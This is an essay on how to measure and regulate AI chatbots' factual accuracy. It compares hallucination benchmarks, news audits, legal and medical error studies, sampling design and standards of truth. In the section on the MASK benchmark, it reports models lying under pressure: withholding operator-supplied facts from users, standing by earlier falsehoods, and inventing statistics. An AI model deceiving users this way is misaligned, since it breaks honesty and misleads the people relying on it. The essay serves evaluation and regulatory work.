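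On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, the leading model after the relaunch depends on the metric. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.1 was wrong on 22% of the questions. Carbon's net score and hallucination rate together imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Fable 5.1 therefore gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon, despite its higher accuracy.

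Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score was outside the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly, and it answered roughly 2% to 4% of them wrongly. That error rate is near the health assistant's limit, on much harder questions than most users ask. But Argon kept it that low by declining, or only partly answering, about half of the questions.

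A model's benchmark score can also rise even as the model becomes more likely to guess. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 gained 7 points on AA-Omniscience over its predecessor while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Anthropic could fairly have claimed from these results that reliability had improved, and a critic that it had declined.

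It can also be unclear which system a score describes. When Claude Fable 5 was given the test in June 2026, it fell back to an older model, Opus 4.8, on 9% of the questions, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Its score therefore describes the two models together and would not apply to a product that used Fable 5 with a different fallback.

### Long answers, claim by claim

A health assistant usually writes several paragraphs rather than a single date or number, and one sentence may be false while the rest are true. Two research teams have dealt with this by splitting an answer into small claims and checking each one.

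Sewon Min, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023. The benchmark prompts a model to write a person's biography, breaks the text into single facts, such as a birthplace or an employer, and checks them against Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of facts that Wikipedia supports, so a true fact missing from Wikipedia counts against the model. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time.

LongFact, which Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, is broader, with 2,280 requests that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. Its companion procedure, SAFE, uses a language model to split each answer into claims, search Google for evidence on each and decide whether the results support it. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of claims. The researchers rechecked 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76.

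A model can get a high percentage of its claims right by writing very little. LongFact's score therefore combines precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports, with recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number a reader would want. A test of compliance with a rule against false statements would use only precision, so a two-sentence answer that omits an important warning could score perfectly.

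Results also depend heavily on whether a benchmark scores individual claims or whole answers. If an answer contains 30 claims and each is independently 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so about a quarter of such answers would contain at least one false claim. To keep that share to 2%, a system would need to get about 99.93% of its claims right. Real errors tend to cluster in the same answers, which makes the requirement somewhat easier to meet, and not every false claim is material. Claim-level scores are probably the best data for applying the 2% rule, but a company that quoted one directly would appear far safer than it was.

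### Faithfulness to documents

Many products answer from documents supplied to them. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of this ability, called grounding, among its four tests of factual accuracy. Human raters chose documents from fields such as finance, medicine and law, some of them tens of thousands of words long, and wrote a request for each. The model has to answer from the document alone, and other models judge whether it did. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 74.2%, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%.

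The raters avoided requests that need expert knowledge, so a good score on the medical documents shows careful reading rather than medical competence. The test also doesn't measure whether the document is right, so an assistant that corrected an outdated leaflet from memory would fail.

The company Vectara runs a narrower test in which a model summarizes an article. Since 2023, a detection model called HHEM has checked the summaries for content the article doesn't support. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by Vectara's researchers, discusses the limits of such detectors and introduces FaithJudge, a language-model grader that uses human-labelled examples of hallucinations.

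Vectara has also changed the articles in its hallucination leaderboard, explaining that the original set had "served its purpose" and that current models needed a harder one. The new set has over 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, according to Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*. The best models had hallucination rates below 1% on the old set, while several leading reasoning models started above 10% on the new one. If a law had required a rate below 2% on this leaderboard, a product that passed easily would have clearly failed after a private company updated its test, even though the product had not changed. A rule that cites a benchmark has to cite a fixed version of it, and someone has to decide when that version has become too easy.

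### Honesty under pressure

MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, compares a model's statements with what the model appears to believe, whereas the tests described so far compare them with facts about the world or with a document. It was the first large test to separate honesty from accuracy in this way.

Each of MASK's 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Testers ask the model about it three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Separately, the testers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in MASK, which include inviting the model to invent statistics, stand by an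 earlier falsehood, or hide from the user facts that the operator has privately given it.

A grader model then identifies which version of the proposition each response asserts, and a program compares them. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the tested model's belief. If the tested model evades the question or has no consistent belief, the result does not count as a lie.

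Ten prominent models of early 2025 all lied often, from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Those models are now old, but the comparison between honesty and accuracy is still instructive. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest. The rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, where 1 means that two orderings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

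Part of that fall may come from how MASK scores models. MASK does not count a model as lying if it has no consistent belief, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models answer more consistently. Small models may therefore look honest partly because they lack consistent beliefs. Even so, the results do not suggest that more knowledgeable models are more honest.

In a scenario like those in MASK, a customer might ask for a misleading press statement. A model that writes one has helped to deceive the public but hasn't deceived the customer. Ren and colleagues exclude obvious fiction and role-play, and try to choose requests whose results could plausibly mislead someone. They build the intent to mislead into the examples and do not check for it in each response. A company could reasonably answer that its model was following instructions, which is a different fault from telling a patient something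 the model believes to be false.

MASK is also too imprecise for a strict limit. When researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time. The score depends on how the model is deployed. A short instruction to be honest raised the honesty of one small model, Llama-2-7B, by about 12 percentage points.

### Audits of products in use

Benchmarks usually test a model through a developer's interface, under controlled settings. Audits test the chatbots that the public uses, including any search tools and hidden instructions the company has added. The two best-known audits are about news.

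The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published an audit of AI assistants with the BBC in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They assessed about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. That figure includes sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, which affected 31% of answers, so it is not an error rate, though reports often quoted it as one. Major accuracy problems affected 20%.

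Using expert graders and testing real products are considerable strengths, and few benchmarks cover as many languages. But the broadcasters had a stake in the results, because they were judging how companies that compete with them for readers treated their journalism. Many of their criteria also depend on editorial judgment, and a company facing a fine would challenge the results on both grounds.

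NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, runs a smaller, recurring audit. It picks ten false claims circulating online and asks ten chatbots about each in three ways: as a neutral user, as a user who assumes the claim is true, and as someone who wants to spread it. In August 2025, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 35% of their responses, up from 18% a year earlier.

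The near doubling is less alarming than it looks because the chatbots also answered more often, which produced both more falsehoods and more corrections. They declined to answer 31% of the time in 2024 and never in 2025. Among responses that engaged with the claim, the share repeating it rose from about 26% to 35%. The share of all responses that corrected the claim rose from 51% to 65%.

NewsGuard's audit gives each chatbot 30 prompts, so one response moves a score by more than three percentage points. The prompts all concern claims that NewsGuard selected because they are false and spreading, and a third are written as if by a propagandist. They are not a random sample of what people ask, so the score is a poor guide to how chatbots answer ordinary questions. NewsGuard also sells data on false claims to AI companies, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem. The audit is useful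 for finding a specific weakness, and repeating it shows changes over time.

### Whether the rankings agree

The FACTS tests allow a direct comparison because Cheng and colleagues ran the same 15 models on all of them. Besides grounding, the tests cover recall of facts from memory, questions that need a web search, and questions about images. The table gives six models' scores and their ranks among the 15.

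| Model | Recall | Web search | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% (1st) | 83.8% (1st) | 69.0% (4th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% (2nd) | 63.9% (13th) | 74.2% (1st) |
| OpenAI o3 | 57.1% (4th) | 74.8% (4th) | 36.2% (14th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% (9th) | 60.0% (15th) | 69.9% (2nd) |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% (10th) | 73.2% (6th) | 62.1% (5th) |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% (14th) | 67.9% (7th) | 58.3% (7th) |

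Across all 15 models, the rank correlation is only about 0.28 between recall and grounding, 0.23 between recall and web search, and practically zero (0.04) between grounding and web search. Fifteen models are too few for precise estimates, and several are closely related. Still, if these tests measured one general quality of truthfulness, they should rank the models much more similarly.

The two news audits differ even more sharply, ranking the four chatbots they both tested in opposite orders. In NewsGuard's audit of August 2025, Gemini repeated false claims least often (17%), followed by Copilot (37%), ChatGPT (40%) and Perplexity (47%). In the EBU's study, Perplexity had the lowest share of answers with a significant problem (30%), followed by ChatGPT (36%), Copilot (37%) and Gemini (76%). Copilot and ChatGPT are too close for their order to mean much, but Gemini is best in one audit and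 by far the worst in the other, mainly because the EBU counted poor sourcing and NewsGuard did not.

Tests of similar abilities can also rank models differently because they score answers differently. Claude 4.1 Opus led the first AA-Omniscience ranking but came eighth of 15 on recall in FACTS, which counts only correct answers. It declined or hedged on 30% of the FACTS questions, and AA-Omniscience rewards doing so. On the FACTS image questions, an answer must include the essential facts and contradict none of the reference facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on this measure, but GPT-5 mini moves from fifth place to first if only the absence of contradictions counts. Contradictions are what would matter for testing compliance with a rule against false statements, so the headline score would favour the wrong model.

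A single test can miss a large improvement between models. A buyer who looked only at recall in FACTS would see no improvement from o3 to its successor, GPT-5, which scored 57% and 56% respectively. On grounding, however, GPT-5 scored 70% and o3 only 36%. OpenAI also reported in 2025 that GPT-5 with reasoning produced about six times fewer hallucinations than o3 on LongFact and FActScore.

The tasks demand different abilities, which helps explain these differences. A recall score depends on what the model learned in training and on whether it guesses when unsure. Grounding requires the model to use only what the document contains, so a well-informed model may fail by adding other facts, even true ones. A search test rewards good queries and the ability to combine several sources. On MASK, a model that can answer correctly may still give a false answer because the situation seems to call for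 it. Improving one of these abilities need not improve the others, and could make some of them worse.

### Which instrument suits which duty

American federal agencies must buy models that answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. AA-Omniscience matches this requirement best because it penalises wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance. If an agency mainly wants to use a system on its own files, a grounding test, which checks whether answers are supported by supplied documents, is more relevant. Such a test also suits the Department of Energy's clause on "factual, grounded outputs" and advertised error rates like that of Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records. But a score on news articles would not substantiate a claim about clinical notes, which are full of abbreviations and contradictory entries.

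TruthfulQA is the closest match to China's prohibition on content "grossly inconsistent" with common scientific knowledge. Its questions target this kind of error, but it requires literal truth, while the Chinese standard also accepts "mainstream perception". NewsGuard's method would suit the Chinese heading on false and harmful information. FActScore is the closest match to the GDPR because it checks individual statements about named people, though its average score could not settle an individual complaint.

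MASK is less suited than it seems to testing for deception under the FTC's theory, which concerns a company that conceals why its model gives distorted answers. If a developer trained a model to give the same distorted answer even to neutral questions, MASK would record that answer as the model's belief and score the model as honest.

An audit that checks the finished product's answers claim by claim is the closest model for testing the health assistant's 2% rule and the EU's requirement that accuracy suit a system's intended purpose. No public leaderboard offers such an audit for a particular assistant. The expert-built test by Norman and colleagues had only 64 questions, on medical diagnosis and voting procedures. A regulator would need far more questions, chosen to represent what the assistant's users ask.

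## How error rates depend on the domain and the questions chosen

No assistant has a single error rate, because the rate depends on the mix of questions. If an assistant is wrong on a share *a* of ordinary questions and a share *b* of difficult ones, and difficult questions make up a share *s* of its use, its overall rate is

(1 − *s*) × *a* + *s* × *b*.

An assistant that fails on 1% of routine questions and 8% of questions about drug interactions meets a 2% limit on its overall error rate as long as no more than one question in seven is about interactions. A new contract with a clinic for older patients, who tend to take more medicines, could raise that share enough to put the assistant over the limit without any change to the software.

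Which of two products looks safer can also depend on the mix of questions. Suppose the first assistant is wrong on 1% of routine questions and 8% of questions about interactions, while a competitor is wrong on 1.5% and 3%. If interactions make up 5% of use, the first assistant has the lower overall error rate, at 1.35% against about 1.6%. If they make up 20%, the competitor does, at 1.8% against 2.4%. Buyers can calculate the rate for their own mix if a company publishes its error rate for each kind of question, but not if it publishes only an overall rate.

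### Evidence from law

Most of the detailed evidence comes from law, where researchers can check a citation against public records. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts and asked four models more than 800,000 questions about them. On questions with a checkable answer, hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

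Those models are long out of date, but the variation behind their averages is still instructive. When asked which court had decided a case, GPT-4 made no errors on Supreme Court cases, but it was wrong on 49% of appeals court cases and 83% of district court cases. Part of the reason is that the citation in the question reveals the level of the court, which leaves one possible answer for the Supreme Court, 13 for the appeals courts and 94 for the district courts. But GPT-4 named the wrong author for 80% of Supreme Court opinions, so even questions about famous cases were not always easy. The 58% therefore depends partly on which tasks the researchers chose to include.

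Commercial legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, meaning they search a collection of documents and then write an answer from what they find. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to three such tools. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that nobody could suspect them of keeping only the ones the tools got wrong. Two of the tools hallucinated on just over 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's did on about 33%. The researchers counted both false statements and true statements with a citation that did not support them as hallucinations.

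About 40% of the questions used by Magesh and colleagues were general legal research, 35% depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 15% asked for simple facts and 11% contained a false premise. They deliberately made the set hard and state that their figures do not estimate the error rate in everyday legal work. They wanted to check advertised promises to end hallucinations, and a hard set is fair for that purpose.

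Vals AI's July 2025 study of legal research products, *VLAIR*, came closer to ordinary work. Law firms supplied 200 questions of the types they considered most representative of private practice. Three legal products and ChatGPT scored 78% to 81% for accuracy. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not fall. Lawyers working without AI scored 69% overall, against 74% to 78% for the products, so a 2% limit may be stricter than anything users of legal research have had before. Vendors could withdraw their products before publication, which may have made the published results look better than the market as a whole.

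Error rates depend on the kind of source cited as well as the kind of question. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had three older models write 189 answers to essay questions, and a law graduate checked every statute and precedent cited. The models had invented or misquoted 14.8% of the 2,575 statutes and 66.9% of the 441 precedents. The combined rate was 22% because the answers cited nearly six times as many statutes as precedents. With equal numbers of each, it would have been 41%. Rates also varied by subject, from 14.8% in administrative law to 41.4% in criminal procedure.

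This mix depended partly on what each model cited. OpenAI's o3 got 30% of its legal sources wrong, compared with 11% for GPT-4o, but o3 cited more than four times as many sources and the examiners gave it much higher marks. When test questions are open-ended, a system can look more truthful because it attempts less.

### Medicine and rare topics

The medical figures are older and concern a specialised task. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study of the references that chatbots supplied for systematic reviews, which are structured surveys of medical research. The share of hallucinated references ranged from 28.6% for GPT-4 to 91.4% for Google's Bard. These rates are very weak evidence of how reliable a health assistant is, even though both tasks are medical, because a patient who asks whether a rash is serious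 wants advice, not references.

Even a single discipline is too broad for one error rate. For *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models produce 375,440 citations in 40 fields of computer science. Between 14% and 95% were invalid, depending on the model. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* puts the spread between fields at 51 percentage points. If branches of computer science differ that much, one error rate for "health questions" could easily hide a large gap between questions about the common cold and questions about a rare metabolic disease.

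Obscurity probably explains some of the variation. The same paper describes an analysis of references that GPT-4o generated for 10,000 research papers. Fewer than about half of the references existed, and about 90% of those that did were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field. Dahl and colleagues found a similar pattern in law, where three of the four models did much better on the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases. A test built from well-known topics will therefore tend to underestimate the error rate of a product whose users ask about obscure ones.

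### Language, recent events and the person asking

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight retrieval systems on the EU's data protection law in English and on a national civil code in French. They counted an answer as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or failed to support at least one of its claims. Llama 3.1, a small open model, combined with a keyword search, hallucinated in 30% of its answers on the English text and 46% on the French. GPT-5 with the same search hallucinated less on the French text, in 8% of its answers compared with 20% on the English. Because the two tests differed in both language and law, we cannot tell which caused these differences. To isolate the effect of language, a tester would have to ask the same questions in both languages. Still, the results show that passing a test in one language and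 subject does not guarantee passing in another.

Recent changes cause a different problem, because an answer that was once true becomes false. In 2024, one of the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested still gave the "undue burden" standard as the law on abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court had abandoned that standard in 2022. Live web search helps. In the Vals AI study, ChatGPT, which searches the web by default, cited better sources than the legal products only in the category that required the latest information. A test without questions about recent changes would miss that advantage, and any set of such questions soon goes out of date.

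Users also ask questions that rest on a mistake. Dahl and colleagues asked models about dissenting opinions that the named judges had never written. GPT-4 accepted the false premise for 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals court cases. Llama 2, the worst model on ordinary questions, almost never accepted it, but often only because it denied that the case or the judge existed. The commercial tools were most accurate on false-premise questions. The effect of false premises varies too much between systems for a standard correction to work.

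#### Lay users

Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks measure the best case, because lawyers have already put the facts in order and removed the irrelevant ones. In American state courts, about three-quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases filed each year involve at least one party without a lawyer. Federal judges report that these litigants often leave out important facts or bury them in a long story. When Lou and Shin added typing errors or irrelevant sentences to 100 multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell and their ranking changed. Their objection to the benchmarks is sound, even though the experiment is crude, since even its mildest version had a typing error every four words.

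Das and colleagues also conclude that questions from non-experts are harder, but their results are less clear. Their benchmark labels each question as typical of a legal expert, a civil officer or an ordinary citizen. On the civil code, Llama 3.1 with keyword search hallucinated in 26% of its answers to experts' questions and 80% of its answers to citizens'. For GPT-5 with the same search, the figures were 12% and 3%. Across the eight systems and two bodies of law, citizens' questions had a lower hallucination rate than experts' in 12 of 16 comparisons. One likely reason is that the benchmark's citizen questions are short and clear, such as what the minimum age is for consenting to data processing, unlike the confused accounts that Lou and Shin have in mind. The "citizen" label therefore does not make a question representative of what citizens ask.

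#### New questions on the same subject

Error rates can vary with the questions even when the subject, language and system stay the same. Das and colleagues had an outside legal expert write 142 new questions, half of them on the civil code. The hallucination rate of GPT-5 with keyword search was 8.3% on the original questions and 33.8% on the new civil code questions. It went from best of eight systems to tied for second worst of the six retested. The rate for GPT-4 with the same search fell from 15.5% to 9.9%.

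GPT-5's rate on general research questions alone tripled, from 10.2% to 30.8%, so the new set's much larger share of false-premise questions is not the main explanation for the increase. A separate count, made with a different checking method and limited to claims that contradict the evidence, rose only from 16.6% to 19.7%. Some of the change may also be chance, since there were only 71 new questions on the civil code. Still, under a legal limit of 20% on the main measure, this system would have passed on one set and failed on the other, even though nobody had tried to rig either set.

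### Choosing the target population

A regulator has to decide which questions an error-rate limit covers before anyone can sample them. For a product already in use, the obvious choice is everything users ask, and the most direct test is a random sample of their real questions. The sample reflects users' actual mix of topics and their spelling mistakes, so testers don't have to guess either.

Using logs of real questions raises serious privacy problems, particularly in health. Users reveal pregnancies, addictions and diagnoses in messages they did not write for graders to read. Removing personal details can spoil a question, because the right dose may depend on a deleted age. The company also controls the logs. Magesh and colleagues note that only providers know the real mix of legal queries, and that this mix depends on how reliable people believe the tools to be. If users have learned that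 an assistant is bad at drug interactions, they may stop asking about them, and the logs will then make the assistant look better than it is. A product that has not yet launched has no logs.

Questions written by experts avoid the privacy problem and usually come with a reference answer, which makes grading much easier. They can show that a system handles a defined body of knowledge when the questions are well phrased, but not how often it misleads the public. A pharmacist might ask, "Does clarithromycin interact with simvastatin?", while a patient is more likely to ask whether the chest infection tablets are all right with the cholesterol ones. The questions in the Vals AI study were also tidier than real requests, because they specified which jurisdiction to search and allowed no follow-up.

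Stratified sampling divides the population into groups, such as routine questions and drug interactions, and draws a set number from each so that rare but dangerous topics appear often enough to measure. The tester must then weight the results by each group's share of real use. Suppose the assistant answers 500 routine questions with 5 errors and 500 interaction questions with 40. The raw error rate is 4.5%, which clearly fails. If interactions make up a tenth of real use, the weighted rate is 1.7%, which passes. Dahl and colleagues stratified their cases by year and place, which was sensible for comparing courts. But lawyers do not spread their questions evenly over two centuries of cases, so the study's average does not describe a typical lawyer's experience.

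The weights usually come from the logs. Using the logs this way can pose much less risk to privacy, because the regulator needs only the number of questions in each group. An auditor could check a small sample of the company's sorting, and experts could write the test questions. Such a test would still miss differences within groups, like the one between Das and colleagues' two sets of research questions, unless the experts worked from real examples of how users write.

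Deliberately hard questions can raise error rates. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) asked models to choose the statement that describes what a cited case decided. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct statement with a wrong one, so the right response was "none of these". Six generative models chose a wrong statement in 38% to 86% of those items. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had been right 88% of the time when the correct statement was always present.

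This is good evidence of a weakness that ordinary tests miss, but it does not give an error rate for real use, because Demir decided how many items to alter. A low error rate on hard questions implies an even lower one in practice only if the questions are hard for the system under test. TruthfulQA, for example, includes many questions selected because GPT-3 got them wrong, and a later model may fail on different ones. For the health assistant, a reasonable design would apply the 2% limit to a weighted sample and report results on a hard set separately.

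### Certification for a stated use

A company could argue that a certificate need only cover a stated use, such as general information about common illnesses, in English, for adults, rather than every possible question. Regulators approve medicines for particular conditions in much the same way, and the EU's AI Act already ties accuracy to a system's intended purpose. The argument is probably right for a narrow product, such as a tool that summarises discharge letters for one hospital, because testers can list and sample its inputs.

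If the company excludes drug interactions from the stated use, the assistant's certified error rate drops to 1%, but users who haven't read the certificate will still ask which pills they can combine. A regulator could compare the stated use with the logs and reject a scope that leaves out a fifth of real questions. It could also require the assistant to decline questions outside the scope, but the test would then have to include such questions to check that it does.

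Demir's results suggest that declining at the right moment is hard. Jev, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, was the most cautious of the ten models Demir tested. It still chose a wrong statement in 30% of the items that had no correct one, and it declined 26% of the items that had one. Recognising that a question is about drug interactions is probably easier than recognising that a legal authority is missing, but a strict boundary will still prevent some useful answers.

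General-purpose assistants have no single narrow use that a developer could specify. People ask them about homework, recipes, tax and chest pain, and an average error rate across all these topics can hide a high error rate in one of them. If health questions made up 3% of an assistant's use, and it got 20% of them wrong but only 1% of everything else, its overall error rate would be just under 1.6%, which would pass a 2% limit.

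Separate certificates for health, law and other sensitive subjects would expose that failure, but they would also multiply the cost of testing, and someone would have to define the boundaries between subjects. For example, "Can I drive after taking this antihistamine?" is both a medical and a legal question. The company could not sensibly make a general assistant refuse every uncertified subject, so certified and uncertified answers would appear in the same conversation. Unless the product marked which answers were certified, a user might reasonably assume that they all were.

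## Deciding what counts as true

To grade the health assistant's answers, testers need reference answers or sources, which researchers call the ground truth. Testers can look some of these up in a minute, but others depend on evidence that physicians dispute. A company facing a fine over a disputed answer will want to know who decided it was wrong.

### Which questions have an answer

Health questions differ in what would settle them, and so in whether a wrong answer can fairly carry a legal penalty.

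| What settles the question | Health example | Can a wrong answer carry a penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| A record | What is the maximum daily dose on this packet? | Yes, if the rule names the record |
| Expert consensus | Do antibiotics cure a cold? | Yes |
| Nothing yet, because experts dispute the evidence | Does moderate drinking protect the heart? | Only for misreporting the evidence or claiming too much certainty |
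| A definition or a value judgment | Is obesity a disease? Is another round of chemotherapy worth it? | Not for the conclusion, but possibly for false facts that support it |
| The latest version of a changing fact | Has the maker recalled this inhaler? | Yes, judged by the date of the answer |

Even records can conflict. In the United States, the Extra Strength Tylenol label limits adults to 3,000 milligrams of paracetamol a day, while British packets of same-strength tablets allow 4,000. When a fact changes, a test needs to specify the date of the change and how long companies have to update their systems. Weeks could be reasonable for a revised guideline, but a recall of a dangerous product is more urgent.

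Some questions have no correct answer that a reference work could supply. For *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen asked three leading models to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three lists included Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but the third name was Albert Einstein on ChatGPT's list and Henry Ford on Claude's and Gemini's.

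Many answers mix judgment with fact. A patient who asks whether more chemotherapy is worthwhile needs survival figures and perhaps a recommendation. A tester can check the figures but should not grade the recommendation. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) accept that individual facts in a model's output can be right or wrong, but they argue that accuracy has no clear meaning for the model's behaviour as a whole. That is a fair objection to calling a model "accurate" without qualification. It is a weaker objection to the 2% limit, which is based on counting individual errors over a defined set of questions.

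The boundary between consensus and dispute is the hardest to draw, because two reviewers can disagree even when the evidence is clear. One may have misread the question or remembered an old guideline. Much of the disagreement in factuality research seems to come from such errors. Google DeepMind's researchers rechecked a set of disputed claims and sided with their automated checker, SAFE, over the human annotators in about three-quarters of them. Lin and colleagues suspected that some of the disputes over TruthfulQA's answer key came from mistakes by their outside reviewers.

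Neither study shows how much of the disagreement was real dispute. The SAFE claims came from biographies, where a search usually settles the question, and medicine probably has more questions that further checking wouldn't settle. A tester could measure how many. Suppose two physicians independently write reference answers to 1,000 questions and differ on 80. They exchange sources, answer again, and now differ on 20. Mistakes and oversights explain the other 60, and the remaining 20 may be real disputes. Those 20 are 2% of the set, which equals the assistant's entire error allowance, so they could easily determine whether it passes. Testers should grade those questions differently or leave them out of the pass mark.

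### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues would penalise only "negligent falsehoods", which an evaluator identifies in two steps. The evaluator first decides whether a statement is unacceptably likely to be false, given everything now known, including facts that emerged after the statement. The evaluator then asks whether an AI system of that time could have recognised the problem from the information it had or should have had.

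Unlike an accusation of lying, this standard requires no proof of intent. It also works for products with many components. Suppose one model looks up doses, another writes the replies, and the second passes on an error that the first could have caught. Even if neither model contradicted its own beliefs, the company can be responsible because the product could have avoided the error.

Evans and colleagues suggest a way to quantify negligence. Evaluators give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1, and a group of comparison AI systems, trained to predict such scores, also scores it. The statement is negligent if both scores fall below a set threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the health assistant tells a user that grapefruit juice is safe with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug with which it interacts. The evaluators give this statement 0.05. If the comparison systems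 give it 0.1, it is negligent. If researchers had discovered the interaction only last week, the comparison systems might give it 0.7, and it would not be negligent.

Evaluators compare a system with AI systems in general because a company could otherwise escape liability by deploying a weak model. But if every system repeats the same popular misconception, none of them looks negligent. Evaluators also have to choose the threshold, select the comparison systems and decide what information the developer should have supplied. A statement that is more than 50% likely to be true may still be unacceptable if the system presented it as certain. Evaluators also need to understand the subject at least as well as the systems they judge, which was safer to assume in 2021, when Evans and colleagues wrote, than it is now.

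A regulator could count every materially false answer towards the 2% limit and use negligence to set the size of the fine. Negligence is probably a poor basis for the limit because a patient who takes the wrong dose suffers the same harm whether or not the system could have avoided the error.

### True statements that mislead

Suppose a user who is 30 weeks pregnant asks about ibuprofen for back pain, and the assistant replies that it is an effective and widely used painkiller. The reply is true, so it passes a test that checks only for false statements, but it omits that doctors advise against ibuprofen at that stage of pregnancy because it can harm the baby.

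As a partial remedy, Evans and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions, which they call "truthfulness amplification". For example, a user might ask whether they would change their mind about the answer after researching it for a day. The assistant then has to reveal the omission, decline to answer, or state a plain falsehood, which the standard does cover. Testers could automate such questions, but patients are less likely to ask them, because those who suspect nothing have no reason to.

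For an ambiguous statement, Evans and colleagues would score each interpretation and weight it by how likely a listener is to adopt it. Suppose the assistant describes a medicine as "safe in pregnancy" when it is safe only in the early months. If 70% of users would take this to mean the whole pregnancy (scored 0.1) and 30% would take it to mean the early months (scored 0.9), the statement scores 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. It would fall below a threshold of 0.4 even though one interpretation is nearly correct.

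Advertising law is broader. The FTC's 1983 policy on deception, which Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) discuss in *Comments of TechFreedom*, covers omissions and applies to "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". It would cover the ibuprofen reply, but it gives graders little guidance. A compliance test could be more specific by listing, for each question, a few facts that a safe answer must include, such as the pregnancy warning. Testers would then report omissions separately, because a rule against false statements does not cover them.

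### Official standards when the consensus changes

Under China's standard GB/T 45654-2025, providers should bring outputs closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The "truth-seeking" principle behind the American memorandum M-26-04 is that models should prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty. Szóka and colleagues quote the same wording from a contract clause the government proposed in June 2026.

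Advice on peanuts shows how differently these standards can work. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of children at high risk of allergy to withhold peanuts until the age of three. In 2008 it found no convincing evidence for delay. In the LEAP trial, which followed 640 high-risk infants in Britain and was published in 2015, 17% of the children who avoided peanuts were allergic to them at age five, compared with 3% of those who ate them regularly. Since 2017, American guidelines have recommended introducing peanuts to the highest-risk infants at four to six months, after a doctor has assessed them.

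If the health assistant had existed in 2005 and told parents to wait until their child was three before introducing peanuts, it would have matched mainstream perception but probably made allergies more likely. Advice to introduce peanuts early would have been right but would have conflicted with the standard. By 2018, the two halves of the Chinese phrase could have required different answers, because scientific knowledge had changed while many parents presumably still believed the old advice.

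The American wording works better for the 2005 case because it requires answers to acknowledge uncertainty. The evidence for waiting was thin, so a good answer would have given the official advice and added that little research supported it. An unqualified "wait until three" should have failed, though an evaluator would have found it hard to fault advice that the country's leading paediatricians endorsed. The rest of the wording is less helpful because "scientific inquiry" and "objectivity" describe a good attitude to evidence but do not specify which source a tester should trust when two conflict.

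A regulator also needs a way to revise its verdicts. Evans and colleagues propose that evaluators mark many judgments as provisional, keep re-examining them, and, where feasible, cancel or reverse a penalty if the statement that was penalized turns out to be true. A refund can undo a fine, but a company that had to withdraw its product for three years may never get its users back. The heaviest penalties should therefore depend only on questions whose answers are very unlikely to change.

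### The government as arbiter of truth

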